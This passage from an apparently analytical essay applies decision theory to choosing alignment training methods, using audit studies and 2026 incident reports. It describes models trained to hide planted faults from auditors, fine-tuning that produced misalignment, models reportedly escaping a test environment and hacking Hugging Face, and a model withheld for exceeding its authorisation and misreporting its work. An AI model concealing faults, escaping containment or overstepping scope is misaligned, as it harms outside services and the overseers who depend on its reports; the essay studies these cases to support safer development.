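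That suggests setting a ceiling, a misbehaviour rate above which the developer will not release the model. With a ceiling of 12%, the predictable method always passes and the high-variance method passes 70% of the time. With the 5% ceiling considered earlier, only the high-variance method can pass. A ceiling from 10% up to just under 25% favours the predictable method, and one from 2% up to just under 10% favours the high-variance method. The developer can apply this rule without knowing p, as long as the high-variance method has some chance of working.

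The ceiling is likely to fall as models become more capable. If the occasions for misbehaviour and the harm done on each both double, the tolerable rate falls to a quarter, for example from 12% to 3%. A method that reliably reached 10% would have been the right choice for the first model but would no longer meet the ceiling.

One problem with ceilings is that a model at 9.9% and a model at 2% both pass a 10% ceiling, although the second is much safer. Measurement error can also change the result for a model near the ceiling. On a test of 100 episodes, a model with a true rate of 10% would score above 12% about one time in five, so even the predictable method would sometimes appear to fail. With a 5% ceiling, the high-variance method makes sense only if the developer will actually withhold a model that fails. A developer that would release it anyway has a 30% chance of giving users a model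 that misbehaves in a quarter of test episodes.

### Working through many futures

Analysts can use Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, to improve options as well as compare them. They list the options and model how uncertain factors affect them. They then simulate each option in many possible futures to find where it fails, revise the options, and test them again.

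*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of both. They used a computer search to select 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a much larger number, and narrowed the analysis to the five assumptions that mattered most. They then measured each policy's regret under each set of assumptions. The combined policy did better than the tax alone when buyers had varied preferences and either learned from using new technologies or benefited from falling costs as use spread. Finally, they searched the full range of assumptions for cases that contradicted this result.

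A small version of the same exercise works for the training example. Suppose the failure probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, and that a failed run could end with a misbehaviour rate, b, anywhere from 15% to 40%. The high-variance method has the lower expected rate whenever p is below

8 / (b − 2)

| Misbehaviour rate if the method fails | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
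| Break-even failure probability | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Varying the failure probability p in steps of 0.1 and the failure severity b in steps of 5 points gives 36 futures. The high-variance method has the lower expected rate in 19 of them and the predictable method in 17. If failures are mild, the high-variance method is worth using even when it fails more often than it works. If they are severe, a failure probability of 0.3 is enough to make the predictable method the better choice. A developer who can't narrow down p might therefore learn more by studying how severe the failures are.

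The high-variance method wins in more of the 36 futures than the predictable method, but its expected rate averaged over all of them is slightly worse, at 10.9% against 10%. Its largest regret is also higher, at 14.8 points, when failures are common and severe. The predictable method's largest regret is 6.7 points, when failures are rare and mild.

The high-variance method does badly because of its severe failures, so a developer might change the options by adding a safeguard that limits those failures, or by planning to fall back on the predictable method after a failed test. Suppose a safeguard limits the bad outcome to 15% in every future but worsens the good outcome from 2% to 4%. The expected rate becomes 4 + 11p, which beats the predictable method in 30 of the 36 futures. In the other six, where p is 0.6, it is only 0.6 points worse. The safeguarded version also wins under minimax regret.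 Experiments would have to show whether a real safeguard could do this, but finding one would help more than settling which rule to use.

This exercise has also been too generous to the predictable method by fixing its result at 10% in every future. Methods that looked steady on familiar tests have failed on others, so its rate on a larger model is uncertain too. If that rate is q, the break-even probability becomes

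(q − 2) / (b − 2)

With b at 25%, the break-even rises from 0.35 to 0.57 if the predictable method does worse than expected on the new model, at 15%, and falls to 0.13 if it does better, at 5%. If the predictable method could end up above 25%, even the worst-case rule might favour the high-variance method.

A fuller analysis would also include usefulness, cost and several kinds of misbehaviour. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the approach as suited to decisions with several objectives. But analysts can test only the futures they include. Manski points out that, in decision theory generally, a list of possible circumstances covers known unknowns, so it leaves out failures that nobody has imagined.

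### Good enough across many futures

Once analysts have modelled the possible futures, supporters of Robust Decision Making often recommend choosing by robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough in as many of those futures as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as a replacement for maximising expected value when the uncertainty is severe.

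The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad trace the appeal of this idea to a worry about relying on best guesses. A policy that looks best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. A developer whose best guess for p is 0.3 would choose the high-variance method, but if p is really 0.6 and failures are severe, the expected misbehaviour rate could be nearly 25%. It seems unwise to risk so much on an estimate the developer knows is weak.

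Under some alternatives, the choice can also depend on a single future. One rule allows any method that does best in at least one of the 36 futures, which permits both methods. Another requires a method to do best in all of them, which rules both out. A third, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average of an option's best and worst results. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it leaves out the results in between. Here it would leave out 34 of the 36 futures, while robust satisficing counts all 36.

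Maximising expected value has a good defence even when the odds are unknown. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence about climate change doesn't settle the probabilities, but advises policymakers to make their best estimates and maximise expected value anyway. Anyone choosing between the two training methods has to treat the risk of failure as either small enough to accept or too large, and estimating it openly at least lets other people check the estimate.

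A second reply, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is that uncertainty about a probability reduces to an ordinary probability. Suppose a developer thinks p is either 0.2 or 0.6 and considers the two equally likely. The overall chance of failure is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

With a bad outcome of 25%, this gives an expected rate of 11.2%, so the developer should choose the predictable method. If developers can weigh the possible values of p against one another, they have a single probability and don't need a special rule.

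This is awkward for robust satisficing, because doing well in "more" futures requires a way to measure how many futures there are. Counting 19 wins out of 36 gives every future the same weight, which looks a lot like giving each the same probability. The result can also depend on the range, so two developers applying the same rule to the same methods could disagree because they considered different ranges of failure probability. If the developer had considered only failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3, the high-variance method would have won in 15 of 18 futures. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, it would have won in only 7 of 24.

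Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Weights on a set of possibilities are probabilities only if exactly one of them is true. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact value of p, there may be no correct value to discover, and the weights would measure something else. They are not sure this works. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply is also harder to use when the futures are states of the world, since one of those will certainly be real.

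For alignment training, the answer may depend on why a method fails. If each run fails independently by chance, p is a real frequency that developers could estimate with enough runs, and the reply does not work. If failure comes from an unknown flaw in the recipe, the flaw is either there or not, and p only expresses the developer's ignorance. The reply is more plausible in that case, but b is a fact about the model, so weighting its possible values equally still looks like assigning probabilities to them.

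Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting, in which each future is a voter, to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of choosing the method that is best in the most futures. In the table above, the high-variance method wins by 19 votes to 17. If the developer adds a second, nearly identical high-variance recipe and the 19 votes split 10 to 9, the predictable method wins with 17, even though it hasn't changed. If each future can instead approve of every method that meets a fixed standard, adding a similar recipe doesn't take votes from the first.

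They argue that the standard should be an absolute level, although work on Robust Decision Making usually measures performance by regret. Regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change which one wins. In the version of the example with a 15% bad outcome, minimax regret favoured the high-variance method. A third method might reach 5% when the high-variance method fails but 40% when it works. Its largest regret would be 38 points, so it loses under minimax regret. But adding it raises the high-variance method's largest regret from 5 to 10 points, so the predictable method, still at 8, now wins.

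Lempert and colleagues defend using regret because decision-makers don't want a choice to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, especially where a catastrophe is possible. They point out that a climate that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero. The same reasoning supports an absolute ceiling for AI misbehaviour, since a dangerous model is still unacceptable even if every other available method would have produced a worse one.

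But the choice then depends mostly on how "good enough" is defined. If it means an expected misbehaviour rate of at most 12%, the predictable method qualifies in all 36 futures and the high-variance method in 23. If it means at most 5%, the predictable method qualifies in none and the high-variance method in 5. Five futures out of 36 is too few to call the high-variance method robust, so a developer with the stricter standard needs a better method or more time.

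Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the dispute. They note that other voting systems might do better still, and that there is not yet a record of good long-term decisions made this way. Some evidence of this kind could come sooner for alignment training than for climate policy, because developers can test a finished model within months, though the failures that matter most may take longer to appear.

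### If caution hands the lead to a rival

None of these rules accounts for competitors. If a developer holds back a model, its users may move to a competitor whose model is no safer. Caution would then change who causes the harm without reducing it, and the more careful developer would lose revenue and influence.

The objection matters more for withholding a model than for choosing between two methods. A developer that uses the predictable method loses its lead only if that method takes longer or makes the model less useful. But with a 5% ceiling, a developer whose high-variance method fails has nothing to release.

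A rough calculation shows when holding back still helps. Let m be the misbehaviour rate of the model held back, r the rate of the rival's model, and s the share of use that would move to the rival instead of not happening at all. If the two models are equally capable, holding back reduces total misbehaviour when

s × r < m

Suppose the failed model misbehaves 25% of the time. If the rival's model misbehaves 20% of the time, holding back the failed model helps even if every user switches to the rival. If the rival's rate is 40%, holding back helps only if fewer than 62.5% of users switch. So the objection can be right, but the more often the failed model misbehaves, the more often the rival's must misbehave for the objection to hold.

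Accepting the objection has different consequences when every developer does so. If three developers each use the high-variance method and their runs fail independently, the chance that at least one ends up with a 25% misbehaviour rate is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the method has a shared flaw, all three may fail together, leaving users with no safer model to move to. Each developer might prefer that all three hold back but be unwilling to do so alone. That is a reason to seek a binding agreement or a common legal ceiling, although neither helps a developer who has to decide before one exists. That developer has to estimate s and r itself, and if it profits from releasing the model, it has an incentive to estimate both too high.

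## Testing a risky method before committing to it

The decision rules above assume that the developer picks one method and accepts the result. Often the developer can instead train with the high-variance method, test the model, and switch to the predictable method if the result is bad. Economists would call this a real option. Having this option makes a wide spread of results less of a drawback, and sometimes an advantage, as long as the developer can use the test to distinguish a good run from a bad one.

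### The value of deciding later

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry each studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. The development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but people will learn more if they wait.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the land will be worth 10 if developed and either 0 or 16 if preserved, with equal odds. Preserving it is worth 8 on average, so a planner who compares averages will develop it now and get 10. A planner who waits to learn the answer will develop in the bad case, for 10, and preserve in the good case, for 16. That gives an average of 13, and the extra 3 is the value of keeping the choice open:

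option value = average of the better result in each case − the better of the two averages

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) shows that this option value can never be negative. He also finds the same expression in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book, in an example where a firm can postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

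Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two ideas differ slightly. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning if the land is preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from postponing development. If developing at once would also earn 1 in the meantime, learning would still be worth 3, but the net gain from waiting would be only 2. The net figure matters more to an AI developer, who has to use time and compute to learn anything.

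### Why a wider spread can help

In the running example, the predictable method has a safety effect of 10 points. Let x be the effect of the high-variance method, which is 18 points with probability 0.7 and −5 points otherwise. A developer who can see x before committing gets

max(x, 10)

This is 18 points in the good case and 10 in the bad one, for an average of 15.6. The misbehaviour rate therefore averages 4.4%, compared with 10% for the predictable method and 8.9% for committing to the high-variance one, so the option to test first is worth 4.5 points.

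Suppose the spread is wider but the average is the same, so that a good run ends at 1% instead of 2% and a bad run at 27.3% instead of 25%. A developer who commits in advance still expects 8.9%. With the fallback, the average falls to 3.7%, because the good runs are better and the developer discards the bad ones. If harm grows with the square of the rate, the wider spread raises the harm score from 190 to 225 for committing in advance, but lowers it from 32.8 to 30.7 for the fallback plan.

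*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a general version of this for a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If the firm's uncertainty about how good AI will be later grows while the average stays the same, the pilot and waiting gain value or stay the same, and the value of immediate deployment doesn't change. The pilot and waiting gain value only if the extra spread puts some outcomes on each side of the point where the firm would change its decision. A high-variance method whose results were always better than 10% would gain nothing from a fallback.

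The benefit of Tewari's pilot is that staff learn to use the technology. The firm then sees exactly how good AI has become before it decides, whereas an AI developer running a training trial sees only a test result.

### When the test misses failures

Suppose the test misses a share m of the bad runs, so that the developer releases them at 25%. The average misbehaviour rate, in per cent, is then

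0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (25m + 10(1 − m)) = 4.4 + 4.5m

With squared harm, the score is

0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × (25²m + 10²(1 − m)) = 32.8 + 157.5m

| Share of bad runs missed | Average misbehaviour rate | Score with squared harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 32.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 64.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.2% | 95.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 127.3 |
| 1 | 8.9% | 190.3 |
| Predictable method only | 10% | 100 |

If the test is perfect and costs are ignored, the fallback plan dominates the predictable method. It does better if the high-variance method works and equally well if that method fails, so it is acceptable even under the worst-case rule. If the test is imperfect, a bad model can still get through. The plan always has the lower average rate in this example, but if harm grows with the square of the rate, it beats the predictable method only when m is below about 0.43.

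The benefit of a wider spread also shrinks as the test misses more bad runs. For each point by which good runs improve, with bad runs worsening enough to keep the method's average fixed, the plan's average rate falls by 0.7 × (1 − m) points. The developer keeps all of the improvement in good runs but avoids the damage in bad runs only when the test catches it.

A good test also makes it less important to know the odds of failure. Committing to the high-variance method has the lower expected rate in 19 of the 36 futures considered earlier. Trying it first has the lower expected rate in all 36 if the test is perfect, and in 28 if the test misses 42% of bad runs. With the imperfect test, it does worse only where failures are both common and severe.

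### How much real tests miss

Running more episodes would do little to reduce m in this example, because a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 25% would score 10% or less on a 100-episode test less than one time in a thousand. Testing the wrong situations is a more likely way to miss a bad run. For example, standard questions alone would have missed nearly all the misbehaviour in the insecure-code models that Dubiński and colleagues trained.

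Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an automated investigator finds a planted fault. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong, and the investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

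The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write varied passages for the suspect model to continue. The agent therefore missed 42% with the best tool, almost exactly the break-even share in the example with squared harm, compared with 64.5% with chat alone.

The match is a coincidence. The figures could be too pessimistic for a real developer, because Sheshadri and colleagues made the faults hard to find on purpose and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best now available. They could also be too optimistic, because the agent knew there was something to find. It could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rate doesn't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model.

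Success also depended on how the model learned the fault. The best tool found more than 80% of the faults that models had learned from documents. It helped much less with faults learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when the models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer whose high-variance method accidentally produces a fault may not know which case applies.

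Different tests can catch problems that others miss. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%, but the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, succeeding 37 times instead of 60. If two tests independently missed 42% and 64.5% of bad runs, together they would miss only 27%. Real tests probably miss some of the same runs, so the combined figure would be higher, but adding a different kind of test should still help more than repeating the same one.

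Audits may also miss a larger share of failures as AI systems grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a toy model in which true alignment falls as a system grows. If audits also catch a shrinking share of the failures, audited alignment can stay flat. A developer in that position would be trying riskier methods because the test results looked steady, even though true alignment was falling.

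### False alarms and the cost of trying

A test can also reject good runs. If it wrongly rejects a share f of them, the developer replaces models at 2% with models at 10%, and the average rate becomes

4.4 + 4.5m + 5.6f

A false alarm does less harm than a miss, but good runs are more common in this example, so a given share of false alarms raises the average more than the same share of misses. With squared harm, misses matter more, and the plan beats the predictable method when

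2.34m + f < 1

For instance, if the test rejects a fifth of good runs, it can miss at most 34% of bad ones. A stricter test usually misses fewer bad runs but rejects more good ones, and this formula gives the rate of that tradeoff.

The plan also needs extra training. With a perfect test, the developer trains 1.3 times on average, because 30% of first attempts fail. This reduces misbehaviour by 5.6 points compared with starting with the predictable method. If the test misses 42% of bad runs and rejects 10% of good ones, the reduction is about 3 points. Whether that is worth the compute and delay depends on how late in training the method comes. Tewari handles competition in the same way, by subtracting what the developer loses by arriving late from the value of waiting or running a pilot.

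As with a ceiling, the plan works only if the developer will withhold a model that fails. Tewari cites a warning from management research that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the right to stop is credible. Suppose a developer has a perfect test but releases half the failed models anyway, perhaps because a launch date is close. This has the same effect as a test with m = 0.5, and with squared harm the score is 112, worse than the predictable method's 100. Writing down in advance which result will end the trial makes it harder for the developer to explain away a failure.

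### Falling back to an earlier snapshot

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested a form of this plan that takes few resources. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. This was ordinary task training that caused broader misbehaviour as a side effect, so the fallback was an earlier snapshot of the same run. For the open models, they looked for the latest snapshot that showed no significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code.

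Misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and seed. In five of them, an earlier snapshot avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, the earlier snapshot kept 75% and 87%. The models learned most of the task before they became misaligned, so going back usually lost little task skill.

The safe stopping point varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and reused it without testing would have trained 12 steps past the safe point in the second.

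The ordinary test missed a problem here too. Early snapshots of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both passed it. Under adversarial prompts, the DeepSeek snapshot held up about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the Qwen snapshot behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model.

### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose first attempt fails might try the high-variance method once more before falling back. If each run fails independently and the test is perfect, both attempts fail only 9% of the time, and the average rate is

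0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 = 2.7%

If both attempts share the cause of the failure, the second fails whenever the first did. The average stays at 4.4%, even though the developer has paid for another run.

After one failure, the developer usually won't know which situation applies. If the two seem equally likely, a second attempt has a 35% chance of working, half of the original 70%. Trying again would lower the expected rate from 10% to 7.2%, which may still justify a short fine-tuning step. A second failure raises the probability of a shared cause to about 77% and lowers the chance that a third attempt will work to 16%. By then, the developer would probably do better to change the recipe.

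### Choosing the best of several runs

When results vary continuously instead of being simply good or bad, a developer can train k models with the same recipe and keep the one with the best test score. Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, work out the benefit for similar problems, such as choosing a job candidate after imperfect interviews. If true quality and test errors both follow normal distributions, the average gain over picking a run at random is

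r × s × E(k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true misbehaviour rate between runs, and r is the correlation between test scores and true rates. E(k) is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

The correlation appears because an unusually good score is partly luck. A run that scores one standard deviation better than average is, on average, only r standard deviations better in truth. With s = 6 points, the gains are:

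| Runs trained | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 8.3 points |

With four runs, improving the test from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 helps more than training six more models. The gains from extra runs also shrink quickly. At r = 0.5, the second run adds 1.7 points, the third 0.8 and the fourth about 0.5.

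Skufca and ben-Avraham prove that if examining two candidates is worth the cost, examining at least three is better. They assume that examining each candidate has a cost and that taking one unexamined costs nothing. A developer's main cost is usually training the extra models, so the rule no longer holds. A second run could add 1.7 points, and a third only half as much for the same cost.

Researchers can't measure r directly, because they never see the true misbehaviour rate in all the situations a model will meet. Correlations between tests give a rough idea of it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests and found an average correlation of 0.107. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports an average of 0.54 between 37 behaviours measured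 across 24 models. Choosing the best of four runs would gain about 0.7 points at the first value and 3.3 at the second.

The higher figure comes from a single test suite, so a shared format may have pushed it up. General capability also had a correlation of 0.72 with alignment in that study. Runs of one recipe should be about equally capable, which removes one reason for their scores to rise and fall together. A safety gain can still be broad even if the correlation across released models is low. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to reward traits such as honesty and caution, and the model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests unlike that data.

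The spread s should include only differences between the runs the developer is comparing, not flaws they all share. The runs also differ less if the developer repeats only the late stages of training. In the small models that Chang and colleagues studied, the order of the safety training explained only 19% of the variance in failure rates, so varying only that order would produce less than half the spread of entirely new data and pretraining runs.

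### The optimizer's curse

The best-scoring run's score also tends to overstate how good the run is. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the highest one is likely to belong to an option whose value was overestimated. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

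*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option is not underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. Since the error for the truly best option averages zero, the error for the chosen one averages at least zero.

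The effect gets weaker when the options really differ, because a clear winner needs less luck. It weakens more slowly than the original paper indicated. For three options one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. Errors that affect all the options alike also reduce the effect, because they don't help one option beat another.

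In the best-of-four example with r = 0.5, the test scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, twice the true spread. The winner will look about 12.4 points better than the average run but really be only 3.1 points better. At r = 0.9, it will look 6.9 points better and really be 5.6 points better.

Picking the highest scorer may still be a good decision even if the estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But a developer who has to stay under a ceiling needs an accurate estimate.

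Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. For normal distributions, this means multiplying a run's apparent advantage by r². The 12.4 points become 3.1, which is correct on average. The correction can also change the choice if the developer has tested some runs more thoroughly than others. A run that looks 9 points better than average on a test with r = 0.5 has an expected advantage of 2.3 points, while one that looks 4 points better on a test with r = 0.9 has an expected advantage of 3.2. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. If the developer overestimates r, the corrected figure will still be too high.

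### How selection wears out a test

Developers also use test scores to make many smaller choices, such as which snapshot to keep or which data to add. *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on safety training for AI agents that act in simulated environments, used 32 tasks to choose the best snapshot for each method and reported results on the same tasks. All its training runs used one seed. For a model that succeeds half the time, a score on 32 tasks has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. If four snapshots were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 9 points better than it was, on average. Using the same tasks for every snapshot probably reduces this overestimate, but the reported scores are still likely to be somewhat high.

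*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, set aside 5% of its training prompts to choose between model snapshots. The researchers ran the ten tests they report only after making that choice, so the results could not influence it.

A developer can also retest the winner on new episodes, which removes the luck of the first set but not the test's blind spots.

A developer is more likely to release a bad model if it keeps training new ones until one passes the test. Suppose a recipe is much worse than expected, so that each run independently has a 90% chance of producing a bad model, and the test misses 42% of bad models. A developer who tries once and falls back if the model fails the test will release a bad model 38% of the time. One who keeps trying until a model passes will do so 79% of the time, because most of the models that pass are bad ones the test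 missed.

The same thing can happen gradually over several generations of models, as developers keep the changes that improve the score. Some of those changes make models safer, and others only help with that test. Eventually nearly every candidate passes, and developers can no longer use the test to tell good runs from bad ones. A developer can delay this by keeping one test out of all training and selection and running it only on the final candidate. If the candidate fails and the developer changes the recipe in response, that test has become part of the selection, and the next candidate needs a new held-out test.

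## Which training decisions can be undone

Trying a high-variance method with a fallback makes sense only if the developer can get rid of a bad result. Going back to an older model is usually simple, because a model is a set of files that are easy to copy. Undoing what the newer model did in the meantime is much harder, and harder still once other people or models have built on it.

| Stage | What the developer can restore | Main cost | What may remain |
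|---|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoint | The exact earlier model | Training done since the copy | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned variant | The model it started from | The fine-tuning | Nothing |
| Full pretraining run | An earlier point in the run, if one predates the fault | Up to the whole run | Lost months |
| Internal use | The previous internal model | Interrupted work | Damage from the model's actions |
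| Release through a service | The previous version, for every user | Disruption for users | Effects on people who used it |
| Released weights | Only the developer's own copies | A corrected release | Everyone else's copies |
| Outputs used to build successors | Models from before its influence | Retraining each successor | Faults that nobody traced |

### Before anyone uses the model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes. A copy from which training can resume needs several times that, but storing it still costs very little compared with training. Developers can restore a model exactly by loading its checkpoint, but not by repeating its training. When Chang and colleagues repeated a small pretraining run from its original seed, they got models with noticeably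 different weak points. A developer who deletes the only checkpoint has therefore probably lost that model permanently.

The checkpoint also has to predate the fault. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and a fault begins 3,000 steps before anyone notices it. Going back discards about 3,500 steps of training on average, because the last clean checkpoint is typically 500 steps older than the fault. To find out when the fault began, the developer has to run the test that exposed it on each of the older checkpoints.

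If fine-tuning introduces a fault, a developer who kept a copy of the original model can easily remove the fault entirely by restoring that copy. Trying to train the fault away is riskier because more training may only hide it. Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code models passed the standard questions after remedial training but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad data.

If a developer includes doubtful material in the pretraining text from the first step, there may be no clean copy of the model to restore, and the only way to remove the material's influence is to start again. OpenAI probably had this problem in mind when it chose to study midtraining, which it considered "easier to derisk" than pretraining and therefore more likely to be adopted by developers. Its researchers could start all three versions in their experiment from one pretrained model.

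Suppose, in invented units, that pretraining costs 100, midtraining 2 and all later training 20. Comparing three versions of a method then costs

in midtraining: 100 + 3 × (2 + 20) = 166

in pretraining: 3 × (100 + 20) = 360

Discarding a failed version wastes 22 units in the first case and 120 in the second. This advantage shrinks as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, because the developer has to repeat the later training for every version to see how the finished model behaves. If later training also takes 100 units, the totals are 406 and 600.

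### Easy to undo, hard to rely on

Later training may also undo effects of midtraining that a developer wants to keep. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about badly behaved AI systems made the model score worse on questions close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear during later reasoning training. This would help a developer who had included harmful text by mistake, but helpful documents may lose their effect too, since a few contrary examples were enough to overwrite the motives that Baines and colleagues had instilled.

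Suppose later training preserves only a fifth of the high-variance method's effect in the running example. Its 18-point gain becomes 3.6 points, its 5-point loss becomes 1, and its average effect falls from 11.1 points to 2.2, far below the predictable method's 10. Trying the method is now safe but hardly worthwhile. OpenAI suggests that earlier interventions might persist better through reinforcement learning, so the methods that are hardest to test may also be the ones whose effects last.

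Before release, however, a developer can aim for traits that last and still keep the decision reversible by saving copies of the earlier model. The developer can return to those copies no matter how firmly the later model has learned a trait.

Mistakes discovered late are harder to correct when training has produced durable traits. Suppose a developer learns after a year that its specification contained a mistake. A little corrective training might fix a fragile trait, but if the trait is durable, the developer may have to return to the old checkpoint and lose everything the model has learned since. Methods meant to produce durable traits therefore need the most testing before the developer builds on them.

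### Internal use and the August 2026 pause

A model can do lasting damage without reaching a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Deleting the models would not have recovered any data they had obtained.

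The incident was one reason for the pause that OpenAI described in August. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company had paused much of its model development. OpenAI's account is narrower, and smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing when it published its statement.

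A pause is easy to reverse because the developer can save the run and resume it later, losing time but no training. OpenAI used its pause to separate risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Under the new system, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

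The monitoring lets a developer stop a bad run before it does damage, but it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, even on runs that go well. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays" from the security work as a whole.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. It had also begun encrypting checkpoints. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if the developer never meant to release it.

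### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users (Reuters, published by Geo News as *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

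*OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that the scrapped model did worse on alignment evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist when a task gets hard. Training against laziness may therefore have contributed to the model's overstepping, though OpenAI hasn't publicly established this.

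This was close to the fallback plan in practice. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, found it worse than the old model in important ways, and kept offering the old one. No customers had come to depend on the new model, so none had to give it up.

Jain's statements do not make clear whether OpenAI kept the underlying base model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, notes that the company could still launch GPT-6.1 Astra later. According to one commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, most of the model's training took less than a week. If that is right, OpenAI probably built it on an existing base model and lost little by shelving it. Abandoning a launch after a new pretraining run would be far more expensive, and this case is only weak evidence that a developer would do so.

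OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). An October launch would have given users the upgrade 17 to 47 days earlier.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

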